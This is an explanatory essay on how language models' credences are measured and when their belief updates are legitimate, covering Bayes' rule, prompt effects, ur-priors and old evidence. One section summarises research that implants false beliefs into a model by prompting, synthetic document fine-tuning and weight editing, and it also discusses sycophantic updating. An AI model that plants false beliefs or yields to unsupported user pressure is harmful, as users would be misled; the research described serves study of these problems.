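# Prior and posterior beliefs in language models, and what makes an update legitimate

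## Credence, evidence and how a language model's beliefs are measured

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks a coin is fair has credence 0.5 that the next toss will land heads. Their credence before seeing a piece of evidence is their prior, their credence afterward is their posterior, and the change between them is an update. Researchers now use the same terms for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models also give different probabilities for the same claim at different points in a conversation. A model's answer may change after it works through the question in writing, and again after the user objects.

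It seems reasonable for a language model's forecast to rise after the model processes a relevant news article, but not because the user insisted. An update is legitimate when the evidence or reasoning behind it justifies it, but there is no agreed account of what that justification requires. Most proposals assume a standard for how far evidence should move a credence and a way to get a credence from a program that outputs text.

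### Bayes' rule in odds form

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 1 to 4. Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a claim H and evidence E,

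$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

In words, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the prior probability that a shipment will arrive late is 0.20. The supplier then emails asking to confirm the address. Such emails precede 60% of late shipments and 20% of punctual ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 shipments, 20 are late, and 12 of those come with the email. The other 80 are punctual, and 16 of those come with it. So 12 of the 28 shipments with an email are late.

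A claim with a prior probability below 25% is still more likely false than true after evidence that favours it three to one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change a credence, however striking it is. Bayes' rule does not supply the prior or the likelihood ratio, and most disagreements about whether an update was legitimate are about one of those.

### Weights, context and chain of thought

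A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights and on the context. The weights are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text of the current session, including the user's question, any documents and whatever the model has produced so far. To generate an answer, the software draws a token at random according to the computed probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of asking a model who directed *Fight Club*. The model produces "David" and then, with "David" added to the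 context, "Fincher".

Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. It goes into the context like any other text, and the final answer depends on it. The model's weights stay fixed within a session, so any change in its credence comes from a different context or from random sampling.

### The probability of "yes"

A credence attaches to a claim, while a model's probabilities attach to tokens. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a bridge between the two. Their starting point is the probability of "yes" as the next token after the question "Is it the case that p?". On its own this comes out too low, because a model can also assent with "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting. The sum is still too low, since some probability goes to replies that dodge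 the question, such as a statement that an AI cannot discuss the topic. They therefore divide by the total for assent and dissent together:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here as(p) is the total probability of assenting replies and ds(p) is the total probability of dissenting ones. If assent gets 0.45, dissent 0.15 and evasion 0.40, the credence is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. In practice one can count only "yes" and "no", but how close the result comes to the full ratio has to be tested for each model.

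Keeling and Street reject the same ratio. They argue that replies such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" are neither assent nor evasion, and that if "yes" counts because of what it means, these should count too. But there is no obvious way to merge a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies so that they can ask separately whether a model's hedges match its credence. That is a fair reason to leave out "I am quite sure that p", which contains a plain assent, but a weaker one when the hedge replaces the assent. If a model assigns probability 0.90 to "probably", 0.02 to "yes" and 0.001 to "no", the ratio gives a credence of about 0.95 (0.02/0.021), which is surely not what "probably" means.

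The measured credence also depends on things unrelated to the claim. Keeling and Street point out that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities. Changing the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution over tokens, can also change the result. Halving it from the standard value of 1 squares the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which turns a credence of 0.75 into 0.90. Keeling and Street suggest keeping the temperature used in training.

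The text before an answer can change the probability a model assigns to it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, holding each model's answer fixed and changing only the text in front of it. The average probability of the answer's tokens was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The study scored short factual answers, so the size of the effect may differ for "yes" and "no" answers. But if a study of updating measures the prior with one prompt and the posterior with another, part of the apparent update may still come from the change of prompt.

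### A number the model states

A simpler method is to ask the model for a probability and use the number it outputs. Some researchers have the model choose from verbal labels instead. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). These classes are convenient, but they can't show an update that stays within one class.

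A model's stated confidence is sampled along with the rest of its answer, so it could differ if the question were repeated. Repeating the question shows how much the number varies but does not correct overconfidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared confidence with accuracy on the same items and found that mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence in the token probabilities. Some replies contained no usable number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that similarly concluded that stated confidence is less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. However, Kim and Kang found that changing where they read the token probability changed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset.

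Results for stronger models are much more encouraging. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model sixteen prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They then inferred a single hidden number for each case and tested how well it predicted answers they had held back. For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the number inferred from all the other answers, while weaker models did worse.

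That is evidence that the stated number summarises the model's behaviour, not that it is right about the world. The summary is also incomplete. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability contained everything relevant that the model had extracted from the case, adding the decision would not improve a prediction of the patient's true condition. It did improve the prediction, though only slightly for the strongest models.

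### A second model as judge

Much of what a model writes doesn't include a number or answer a yes-no question. To track credence through a long piece of reasoning, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model, usually GPT-4o, score each step from 0 to 1 for how strongly it expressed belief in the claim.

The judge's score may reflect the judge's own information about the claim. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on what probability a speaker has in mind when using a phrase like "highly unlikely". Seven gave roughly human-like numbers. But the models' numbers depended on whether the speaker's statement was true, far more than human readers' numbers did. A judge with this bias would give the same "probably" a higher score when the claim is correct.

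He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against those of three other models and two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. The people rated only about 20 problems each. Correlation also does not detect when one judge scores consistently higher than another, since adding 0.1 to all of a judge's scores would leave the correlation unchanged. The agreement makes it unlikely that the scores are noise, but several judges could still share a bias.

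### The Brier score

Where the truth eventually comes out, one can check credences against it. The standard measure is the Brier score: code each outcome as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, take the squared difference from the credence, and average over claims. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. (Some authors, Hofweber and colleagues among them, define it as the sum instead of the average, which makes no difference when comparing forecasts for the same set of claims.)

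One outcome cannot settle whether an update was legitimate. If the shipment arrives on time, the posterior of 0.43 scores about 0.18, which is worse than the 0.04 that the prior of 0.20 would have scored, even though the update was correct. Over many shipments with such an email, 3 in 7 of them late, a credence of 3/7 averages about 0.24, which is better than the average of about 0.30 for a credence of 0.20.

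Researchers can also use the Brier score to encourage people to forecast honestly. If the payment for a forecast depends on its score, a person who wants money maximizes their expected payment by reporting their real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this fails for language models, which cannot receive the payment and may have no interest in it.

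The score also supports an argument for coherence, the requirement that credences obey the rules of probability. If someone has credence 0.6 in both a claim and its negation, their squared errors sum to 0.52 whichever is true. Credence 0.5 in each would reduce the sum to 0.50. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case. So anyone who aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent. Whether a language model aims at accuracy is part of a larger dispute.

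### Whether language models have beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but they doubt that this makes the states beliefs. A false belief is defective just because it is false, which is what philosophers mean when they say that belief aims at truth. Imagination has no such standard, so someone who imagines being head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if they aren't one. In pre-training, developers adjust a model's weights so that it predicts existing text. If a model has had no other training, the standard for its internal states is whether they help predict text. A simple, false picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better than a true one. On this argument, a purely pre-trained model has no beliefs.

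Most models in public use have also gone through fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the weights further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Hofweber and colleagues think that when raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for, so that those states can be beliefs. But they acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false.

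Herrmann and Levinstein answer the argument that a model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences. They reply that the goal of training does not determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this, since they allow that a model might represent the world truly as a means of predicting text. But the comparison with evolution also raises a difficulty for their view, because if selection for reproduction allowed humans to have mental states whose standard is truth, it is not obvious why selection for prediction could not do the same for models. To settle the question, Herrmann and Levinstein would look inside the model for a representation of truth, which would count as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the model to produce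 its output.

Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. Researchers can train a separate program, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and these probes do better than chance. This suggests that the activity contains information about truth, but it does not yet show that the model has a degree of confidence in each claim. Keeling and Street add that even if models have credences, current measurement methods might fail to track them.

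Others care less about what belief really is than about whether talk of belief helps to predict behaviour. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, took this view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended speaking of the beliefs of raccoons. The small models they tested, of about 100 million parameters, gave consistent answers across paraphrases of a question less than 70% of the time. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, larger models were more consistent across related questions. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the strongest models were predictable enough from one inferred number that "belief" was a useful description. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

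### Expressed belief

Researchers can study how a language model updates its beliefs without settling whether it has internal beliefs, provided they study only expressed belief, meaning the credence an observer infers from the model's output. He et al. explicitly limit their study in this way. Measuring internal belief is an unsolved research problem, and the output is what users read and act on. If a model's stated probability rises by 0.2 each time a user repeats a claim without giving a reason, that is a fault in a system people consult for advice, whether or not the system has internal beliefs.

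A model may produce an agreeable sentence while whatever drives its other answers stays the same. A measure restricted to expressed belief would count that one sentence as an update. Comparing the model's statements with its decisions, as Yamin and colleagues do, catches some of these cases, but probably not all.

The belief a model expresses also depends on the reasoning already in its context. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate stretches of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probability answers after each stretch. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. The weights and the initial question were the same throughout, so a credence from a language model means little without a record of what was in the context.

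## Why prior and posterior are relative to each other

In the shipment example, 0.43 is the posterior after the supplier's email, and it becomes the prior for the next piece of news about the shipment. He and colleagues call prior and posterior "relative concepts" in a figure caption. They don't argue for the claim, but it matters to anyone who tests how a model updates.

Prior and posterior are arguably relative to each other, because the credence a model has after one piece of evidence is its prior for the next. Every credence a model expresses already rests on some information, even if only what it absorbed in training. The model's history also has no single natural starting point, since it includes, in order, pre-training, fine-tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation), the user's question, the model's own reasoning and perhaps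 a web search. So "the model's prior" is an incomplete phrase, like "the distance to Paris", until someone specifies a starting point, an end point and the evidence that arrives between them.

### One credence, two updates

Suppose that after the email, the carrier's tracking page shows the shipment still at the depot. Among shipments with such an email, this happens to half of the late ones and an eighth of the on-time ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds of 3 to 4 by this ratio gives 12 to 4, a probability of 0.75 that the shipment will be late. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of the 28 shipments with an email, 12 are late and 16 are on time. The tracking page shows 6 of the late ones and 2 of the on-time ones still at the depot, and 6 out of 8 is 0.75.

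The update is 0.55 when measured from 0.20, and 0.32 when measured from 0.43. Both figures are correct, because the first measures the effect of the email and the tracking page together, with a combined likelihood ratio of 12, and the second measures the effect of the tracking page alone.

The tracking page's share of the rise also depends on when it arrives. If it had come first, with the same likelihood ratio, it would have raised the credence from 0.20 to 0.50, and the email would have added the remaining 0.25. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting changes in log odds, since the tracking page adds log 4 whenever it arrives. But the interval still determines which evidence the total includes.

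### How the interval changes a result

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to a bill passing. It raises this to 0.45 after reading a news article, then to 0.70 after reasoning about the question. The user objects without giving a reason, and the model lowers its final estimate to 0.50.

| Starting point | Prior | Update to the final 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.30 | +0.20 |
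| After the article | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| After the reasoning | 0.70 | −0.20 |

An evaluator who looks at the whole conversation will report that the model became more confident. An evaluator studying sycophancy (moving towards a user's view more than the support for it warrants) will report that the model became less confident. Their results seem to conflict if they report only a "prior" and a "posterior".

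He et al. take the belief at the start of a model's output as the prior and the belief at the end as the posterior. One of their tasks is to predict whether a machine-learning conference will accept a paper, given its abstract and peer reviews. Since the reviews come with the question, the "prior" can already reflect them. Some of their system prompts instruct the model to hold to its prior beliefs, or to challenge them. If such an instruction changes the model's opening opinion, the change happens before the measured interval and does not count as an update. Measuring from the start of the output is reasonable for studying reasoning, but it would be wrong for studying how well models learn from peer reviews.

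### Whether updates chain

In probability theory, the posterior from one update serves as the prior for the next. Conditioning on evidence means replacing one's credence in each claim with one's earlier credence in it given that evidence. Conditioning on E and then on F gives the same result as conditioning on both at once.

Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, distinguishes two readings of the rule. On the sequential reading, the rule applies each time a piece of evidence arrives. On the interval reading, it relates the credences at any two times through all the evidence that arrived between them. Meacham considers both readings viable, though each has a drawback. The sequential reading does not cover cases where evidence arrives continuously, because some evidence then arrives between any two moments.

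Language models avoid that problem because text reaches them one token at a time. But a single token is a poor unit of evidence. After "the shipment is", the token "not" could lead to "not late" or "not on time". So even when tokens are read in order, someone has to decide how much text counts as one piece of evidence.

The interval reading has trouble with uncertain evidence. Someone who glimpses a friend through a window in poor light may not become certain that the friend is outside. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, in which the glimpse sets the person's credence that the friend is outside to, say, 0.8, and their other credences adjust to fit. Meacham shows that if the glimpse sets this number regardless of what the person already believed, the resulting credences can depend on how one divides up the time.

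The order of the glimpses can matter too. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that her friend is outside and 0.5 that the friend's car is there. Learning that either was true would raise her credence in the other to 0.8, and learning it was false would lower it to 0.2. One glimpse sets her credence that the friend is outside to 0.8, and another sets her credence that the car is there to 0.3. Her credence that the friend is outside ends at about 0.63 if the glimpse of the car comes last, but at 0.80 if it comes first.

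With language models, one can usually avoid this by treating the text itself as the evidence. The sentence "the port is closed" may be false, but the context certainly contains it, and the posterior from an update on that kind of evidence can serve as the prior for the next.

Errors are a more serious limit, because whether an update is correct can depend on which earlier belief is treated as the prior. Suppose a model overreacts to the supplier's email and goes from 0.20 to 0.60 instead of 0.43. It then reads the tracking page and goes to 0.75. That is the right posterior for a prior of 0.20 and both pieces of evidence. It is too low for a prior of 0.60 and the tracking page alone, because the page multiplies the odds by 4, from 3 to 2 up to 6 to 1, or about 0.86. A model that did go to 0.86 would have updated correctly on the tracking page, but its final belief would be too high given where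 it started.

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, finds it odd to require someone to build on mistakes like this. It seems better to adopt the credence one would have had without the error. So the mistaken 0.60 is the prior for the tracking page only in the sense that the model held it at the time, and it doesn't follow that the model should reason from it.

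### Whether there is a natural starting point

The premise that every credence rests on some information seems safe for trained models. A possible exception is a network whose weights are still random. It would typically give "yes" and "no" similar probabilities after any question, so it would have a credence of about 0.5 in everything. But those credences would be incoherent. For three mutually exclusive explanations of a delay, for example, they would add up to about 1.5, when the total can be at most 1. The network therefore seems closer to having no opinion than to having a neutral one from which it later updated.

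The premise about starting points is easier to challenge. A critic could argue that the model's real prior is its answer to a question with no added context, because the weights become fixed when training ends.

That's a sensible default for studies of conversations, although the answer still depends on how the question is worded. But a study of whether fine-tuning on medical textbooks improved a model's beliefs has to start before the fine-tuning, and a study of what a system prompt contributes has to start before the system prompt.

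### Ur-priors and the pre-trained model

Some philosophers do think that one starting point is special. They call it an ur-prior: a probability function that captures how someone should respond to evidence, before any particular evidence comes in. In Meacham's formulation, a person with ur-prior *up* and current evidence E should have the credence

$$cr(H) = up(H\mid E)$$

The calculation doesn't use intermediate posteriors, so the rule corrects past errors. In the example above, the mistaken 0.60 no longer matters, and the email and the tracking page together raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.75.

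The rule also handles forgetting. Suppose someone sees a fair coin land heads, becomes certain of the result and later forgets it. Ordinary conditioning would keep them certain forever. The ur-prior rule returns their credence in heads to 0.5, because their current evidence no longer includes the result. A model loses evidence in a similar way when a conversation becomes too long for its context and the software drops the oldest text. If the supplier's email disappears but the tracking page remains, the model's credence should fall from 0.75 to 0.5, even though no new evidence has arrived.

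Whether the pre-trained model could be an ur-prior depends on what an ur-prior is. If an ur-prior is a subject's initial credences, the pre-trained model is a poor candidate for an absolute starting point, because its credences already reflect an enormous amount of text. Meacham notes that on several accounts of evidence, a subject can already have evidence when it comes into existence. On those accounts, even a subject's first credences can depend on evidence.

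On what Meacham calls a functional understanding, an ur-prior need not be an actual state. It can be any single probability function that, conditioned on the evidence at each time, yields the credences at that time. A pre-trained model defines such a function over text, since its probability for the next token is its distribution over token sequences conditioned on the text so far. This doesn't guarantee an ur-prior over claims, because the probability that "yes" comes next is not the probability that the answer is yes. A model whose probabilities for text are consistent can still express different credences when the user rewords a question without adding information, and no single function over claims would fit those credences.

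The account that Meacham finds most promising identifies ur-priors with evidential standards, such as what a person finds plausible apart from any evidence. These standards can change over time. A model's weights fit this description fairly well because they determine how it responds to any context. Fine-tuning would then count as a change of standards.

But the standards might then be nothing more than the model's dispositions to express particular credences in each context. Meacham points out that this makes the rule trivial, since it only requires subjects to adopt the credences they are disposed to adopt. A model disposed to give in whenever a user repeats a claim would follow the rule every time it gave in.

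Meacham's preferred version avoids this by using the rational probability function closest to the person's actual standards. But then the weights alone do not determine the ur-prior, because it also depends on which probability functions are rational and how to measure closeness. Meacham admits that specifying these is not easy.

So the pre-trained model can serve as a baseline, but it is not a state of belief that precedes all evidence. Even an ur-prior would be prior only to the evidence that came after it. Defenders of ur-priors can fairly say that we are not always free to choose the interval. To judge whether a credence is justified all things considered, we need an interval that includes all the evidence the subject now has.

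### Double counting and old evidence

An unclear starting point makes it easy to count evidence twice. The 0.43 already reflects the supplier's email. If the email turns up again in a forwarded thread and the model multiplies the odds by 3 a second time, its probability will rise to 0.69 with no new information.

Two pieces of evidence can overlap without being copies. The essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives the example of repeated medical tests. A sick patient who gets a false negative is probably much more likely to get another one from the same kind of test, so the second negative is weaker evidence than the first. In general, the likelihood ratio for new evidence F has to take the earlier evidence E as given:

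$$\frac{P(F\mid E, H)}{P(F\mid E, \neg H)}$$

If the supplier is just as likely to forward the email when the shipment is late as when it is on time, this ratio is 1 for the forwarded copy.

A language model risks double counting evidence when it reads a document whose contents were already in its training data. If the training data covered a company merger in detail, an article about the merger should have little effect on the model's credences. He et al. required questions that models could not answer from memory, such as forecasts of events after their training data ended, and this requirement also limits double counting.

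The opposite mistake is to assume that evidence gives no support because it produces no update. Glymour (1996), in *Why I am not a Bayesian*, a chapter he first published in 1980, presented this as a problem for Bayesian accounts of science, now known as the problem of old evidence. The standard example is Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit shifted in a way that Newton's theory didn't explain. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity explained it, and he took this as powerful support for the theory. But a known fact has credence 1, and conditioning on it changes nothing:

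$$P(E) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; P(H\mid E) = P(H)$$

It seems to follow that a known fact can never support a new theory.

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about how serious the problem is. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, attributes it to an elementary error by Glymour. The philosopher Daniel Garber took the problem seriously and proposed that confidence in relativity rose because of the discovery that the theory entails the orbit. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that solutions like this cannot work and that the classical Bayesian theory already has a simple answer.

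If priors are relative to an interval, part of the puzzle goes away. Measuring how much Mercury's orbit supports general relativity requires a starting point that leaves the orbit out, and Einstein's credences in 1915 already took it into account. Meacham explains that going back to the credences someone had before the evidence arrived doesn't work, because the measured support would then depend on the order in which they learned things. Suppose the claim is that at least one of two ferries is cancelled. Each cancellation supports the claim, but whichever one someone learns about first makes the claim certain, so learning about the other doesn't change their credence in it.

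Asking what the person would have believed without the evidence has problems too. Meacham borrows a case from Patrick Maher about an author who knows her work is popular and takes its popularity as evidence of its importance. If her work were not popular, she would not think popularity was evidence of importance, but it could still be evidence on her actual views.

Meacham's solution is to start from an ur-prior, add the background assumed in the question, and then check whether the evidence raises the theory's probability. How much a fact supports a theory then depends on which background we choose, just as the size of an update depends on which interval we choose.

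If a model's credence stays the same after it reads a document, it may have ignored the document, or it may have already learned the same facts in training. A test that uses the model's credence without the document as the prior cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Priors formed after seeing the data

A useful prior is sometimes hard to state before seeing the evidence. *Good if make prior after data instead of before*, by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, gives the example of whether there are aliens on Earth, starting with a prior of 50%. The evidence includes grainy videos and pilots' reports of objects that fly in impossible ways, but never a clear picture. This would be odd whether or not there were aliens, so dynomight sets the likelihood ratio at about 1. The posterior is then still 50%, which dynomight finds insane.

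The proposed fix is to divide the possibilities more finely:

| Possibility | Prior | Fits the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people rarely imagine evidence | 41% | No |
| No aliens, and people often imagine evidence | 9% | Yes |
| Aliens who leave obvious traces | 49% | No |
| Aliens who allow only confusing glimpses | 1% | Yes |

Only the 9% and the 1% remain, and the evidence fits both equally well, so the probability of aliens falls to 10%. The total prior for aliens is still 50%, but the likelihood ratio has changed. The evidence fits 1 of the 50 percentage points given to aliens and 9 of the 50 given to no aliens, so the ratio is now 1 to 9.

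dynomight would not have thought of these categories without seeing the evidence. The suggested rule is to use the data to find out which categories matter, and then to ask how likely one would have said they were before seeing any of it. If someone could follow this exactly, they would not be double counting, because the evidence would affect how they divided the possibilities but not how much probability each one got. The best argument for the method is that nobody can list every possibility in advance, and that it may approximate what someone with unlimited time would have concluded from a complete prior.

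But it is very hard to know what one would have said. A believer in aliens could accept the same four categories and claim to have given 25% to each kind of alien, 5% to people who imagine evidence and 45% to people who don't. The prior for aliens is again 50%, but the posterior is 25/30, or about 83%. Both sides already know which numbers lead to the answer they prefer. A commenter on dynomight's post makes the related objection that a prior chosen in light of the data loses the usual guarantees of Bayesian reasoning, and suggests splitting the data, using one part to help choose the categories and the other for the update.

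People can't forget the videos on request, but someone evaluating a language model can open a new session that leaves them out and ask for the probability of each category. This works better than asking the model in the original session what it would have said earlier, because the evidence is still in context there. The evidence may still influence the answer in the new session, since the categories may hint at it and the videos may be in the training data.

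### Good updates and bad priors

Some updates are still better than others, even though priors are relative. Once the interval, the prior and the likelihood ratio are fixed, Bayes' rule allows only one posterior. With a prior of 0.20, the email and the tracking page justify a posterior of 0.75, so a model that goes to 0.90 has overreacted.

Almost any single change of credence can be described as conditioning on something. If a user's insistence moves a model from 0.20 to 0.75, we can imagine an event with a likelihood ratio of 12 and claim that the model conditioned on it. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) extends a result by Diaconis and Zabell about when such descriptions are possible. For a prior and a set of possible posteriors, they are possible only if the prior and posteriors satisfy a general form of the reflection principle. Roughly, the prior has to be an average of the posteriors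 it might lead to. A model that would have become more confident whatever the user said fails this condition. Even when such a description is possible, it doesn't show that the user's insistence was twelve times as probable if the claim was true as if it was false.

A correct update can also produce an unreasonable belief. If a model starts at 0.90 for no good reason and receives the supplier's email, it should go to about 0.96, but that posterior is still partly based on an unfounded prior.

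In one of Meacham's examples, someone has a credence of 0.25 in an event to which their own theory gives a chance of 0.5. They then get new evidence that leaves the chance at 0.5. Moving their credence to 0.5 would improve the belief, but it would violate conditioning, which keeps the credence at 0.25.

In *Understanding Conditionalization*, Meacham argues for reading conditionalization as a ban on combining a given prior and evidence with a posterior that doesn't match them, rather than as a duty to update from whatever prior one happens to have. On that reading, someone who moves from 0.25 to 0.5 has still broken the rule at some point, but the fault can lie in the prior. A test that compares only the prior, the evidence and the posterior would detect the mismatch, but identifying which of the two credences was wrong would require separate knowledge of the chance.

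## What can serve as evidence for a language model

Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing what counts as evidence, which is often unclear for a language model. A developer can get the same new answer from a model by showing it a document or by editing its weights, but it's unclear whether the edit gives the model any reason to change its answer.

### Ways to change a credence from outside

At least six kinds of input could raise a model's credence in the false claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F).

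| Input | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Context | A baking textbook that recommends 450°F |
| Tool result | Context | A web search that returns ten cake recipes |
| Image | Context | A photograph of an oven dial in a bakery |
| Instruction | Context | "Answer as if cakes bake at 450°F" |
| Further training | Weights | Thousands of articles that mention 450°F |
| Direct edit | Weights | A calculated change that makes "450" follow a certain phrase |

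The model's own reasoning raises separate questions, because it brings in nothing from outside.

Not everything in a model's context is evidence. The textbook is evidence because it is more likely to recommend 450°F if bakers really use that temperature. The instruction to answer "as if" has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since a user is about as likely to write it whether or not the claim is true. It can properly change the model's answers, because the user asked for a supposition, but it shouldn't change the model's credence. Many real instructions also provide evidence. If an airline's system prompt tells its chatbot to quote a baggage limit of 23 kg, the instruction is also testimony from an organisation that knows the limit.

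The model also has to respond to what makes the input evidence. Suppose its credence in a claim rises by the same amount after a textbook as after an obvious parody of one. The textbook is evidence for the claim, but the rise didn't depend on what makes it evidence.

Researchers can also change a model's answers without changing the context or the weights, through activation steering. This adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering with adding examples to the context in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, while steering it with different strengths. The examples acted like accumulating evidence, with diminishing returns. Steering acted like a change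 of prior, shifting the log odds by an amount that didn't depend on the examples. A formula based on this distinction predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths that weren't used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98.

On this account, steering changes the model's prior and context supplies the evidence. The "belief" in these experiments is about which persona to answer as, so a hundred narcissistic answers in the context are good evidence that the next answer will be narcissistic too, but they aren't evidence that narcissists' views are true.

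### One false fact by three routes

The cake temperature comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used three methods to try to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, usually one at a time.

1. **Context.** A second model wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
2. **Training.** A model wrote 40,000 documents, including research papers, news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim is true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. This is called synthetic document fine-tuning.
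3. **Editing.** An algorithm called AlphaEdit calculated a targeted change to the weights, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking is" would lead to 450°F. The researchers also broke the surrounding story into single sentences and edited those in.

The prompted and trained models both applied most of the false claims even when they weren't asked about them directly. For the cake claim, the tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. The edited models mostly failed such tests. An edit often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others.

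The researchers then challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The trained models usually kept the false belief and often argued back, while the prompted models often gave it up.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that training produces deeper belief than prompting. Depth is a sensible measure if the aim is to make a false belief stick, but it is a poor measure of whether an update is legitimate. A model that has seen many cake recipes in training has strong grounds for baking at 350°F, and one system prompt saying 450°F is weak evidence against them. A careful reasoner should abandon 450°F when someone points out the conflict. If the prompted model made a mistake, it was accepting the claim in the first place,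 and even then it may only have been following the developer's instructions.

Some researchers teach models claims through training rather than in context because they expect models to scrutinize context more. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented claims, such as that OpenAI's leadership requires a certain coding style, because they thought a model would probably disbelieve such claims if it read them in context. This was a reason for their design, not a result, but it fits what happened to the prompted models above.

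The direct edit is the clearest case of a change that merely happens to a model. The algorithm works backwards from the desired output to the weights, and it could just as easily have installed 250°F. The synthetic documents have no better connection to how people bake, since the researchers could have requested them for any temperature. But they at least look like testimony, and the model may be unable to tell that they are fake. A person fooled by well-made forgeries can still have updated correctly on the evidence they had. Whether a trained model can be defended in the same way depends on whether training can give a model evidence at all.

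### The case that updating norms do not yet apply

Hofweber and colleagues call something irrational if it falls short of a rational standard that applies to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if no such standard applies to it, as with a toaster. They think that language models fine-tuned for truthfulness ought to have coherent credences at any one time, but that diachronic norms, which govern how beliefs change over time, don't apply to these models yet.

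Bayesian updating requires a subject to condition on its evidence. Humans get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from what others tell them. A text-trained model perceives nothing, and training it on pictures doesn't change that, since the images in comic books, for example, are not properly connected to the world. Fine-tuning and editing do change what a model believes, but Hofweber and colleagues see these as external modifications rather than the model's own response to reasons. They conclude that the norm of Bayesian updating has nothing to apply to until someone explains what evidence is for a model.

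A model's beliefs should be coherent even when an edit produced them. If an edit makes a model believe that Paris is in Italy while it still believes that Paris is in France, the contradiction is a fault.

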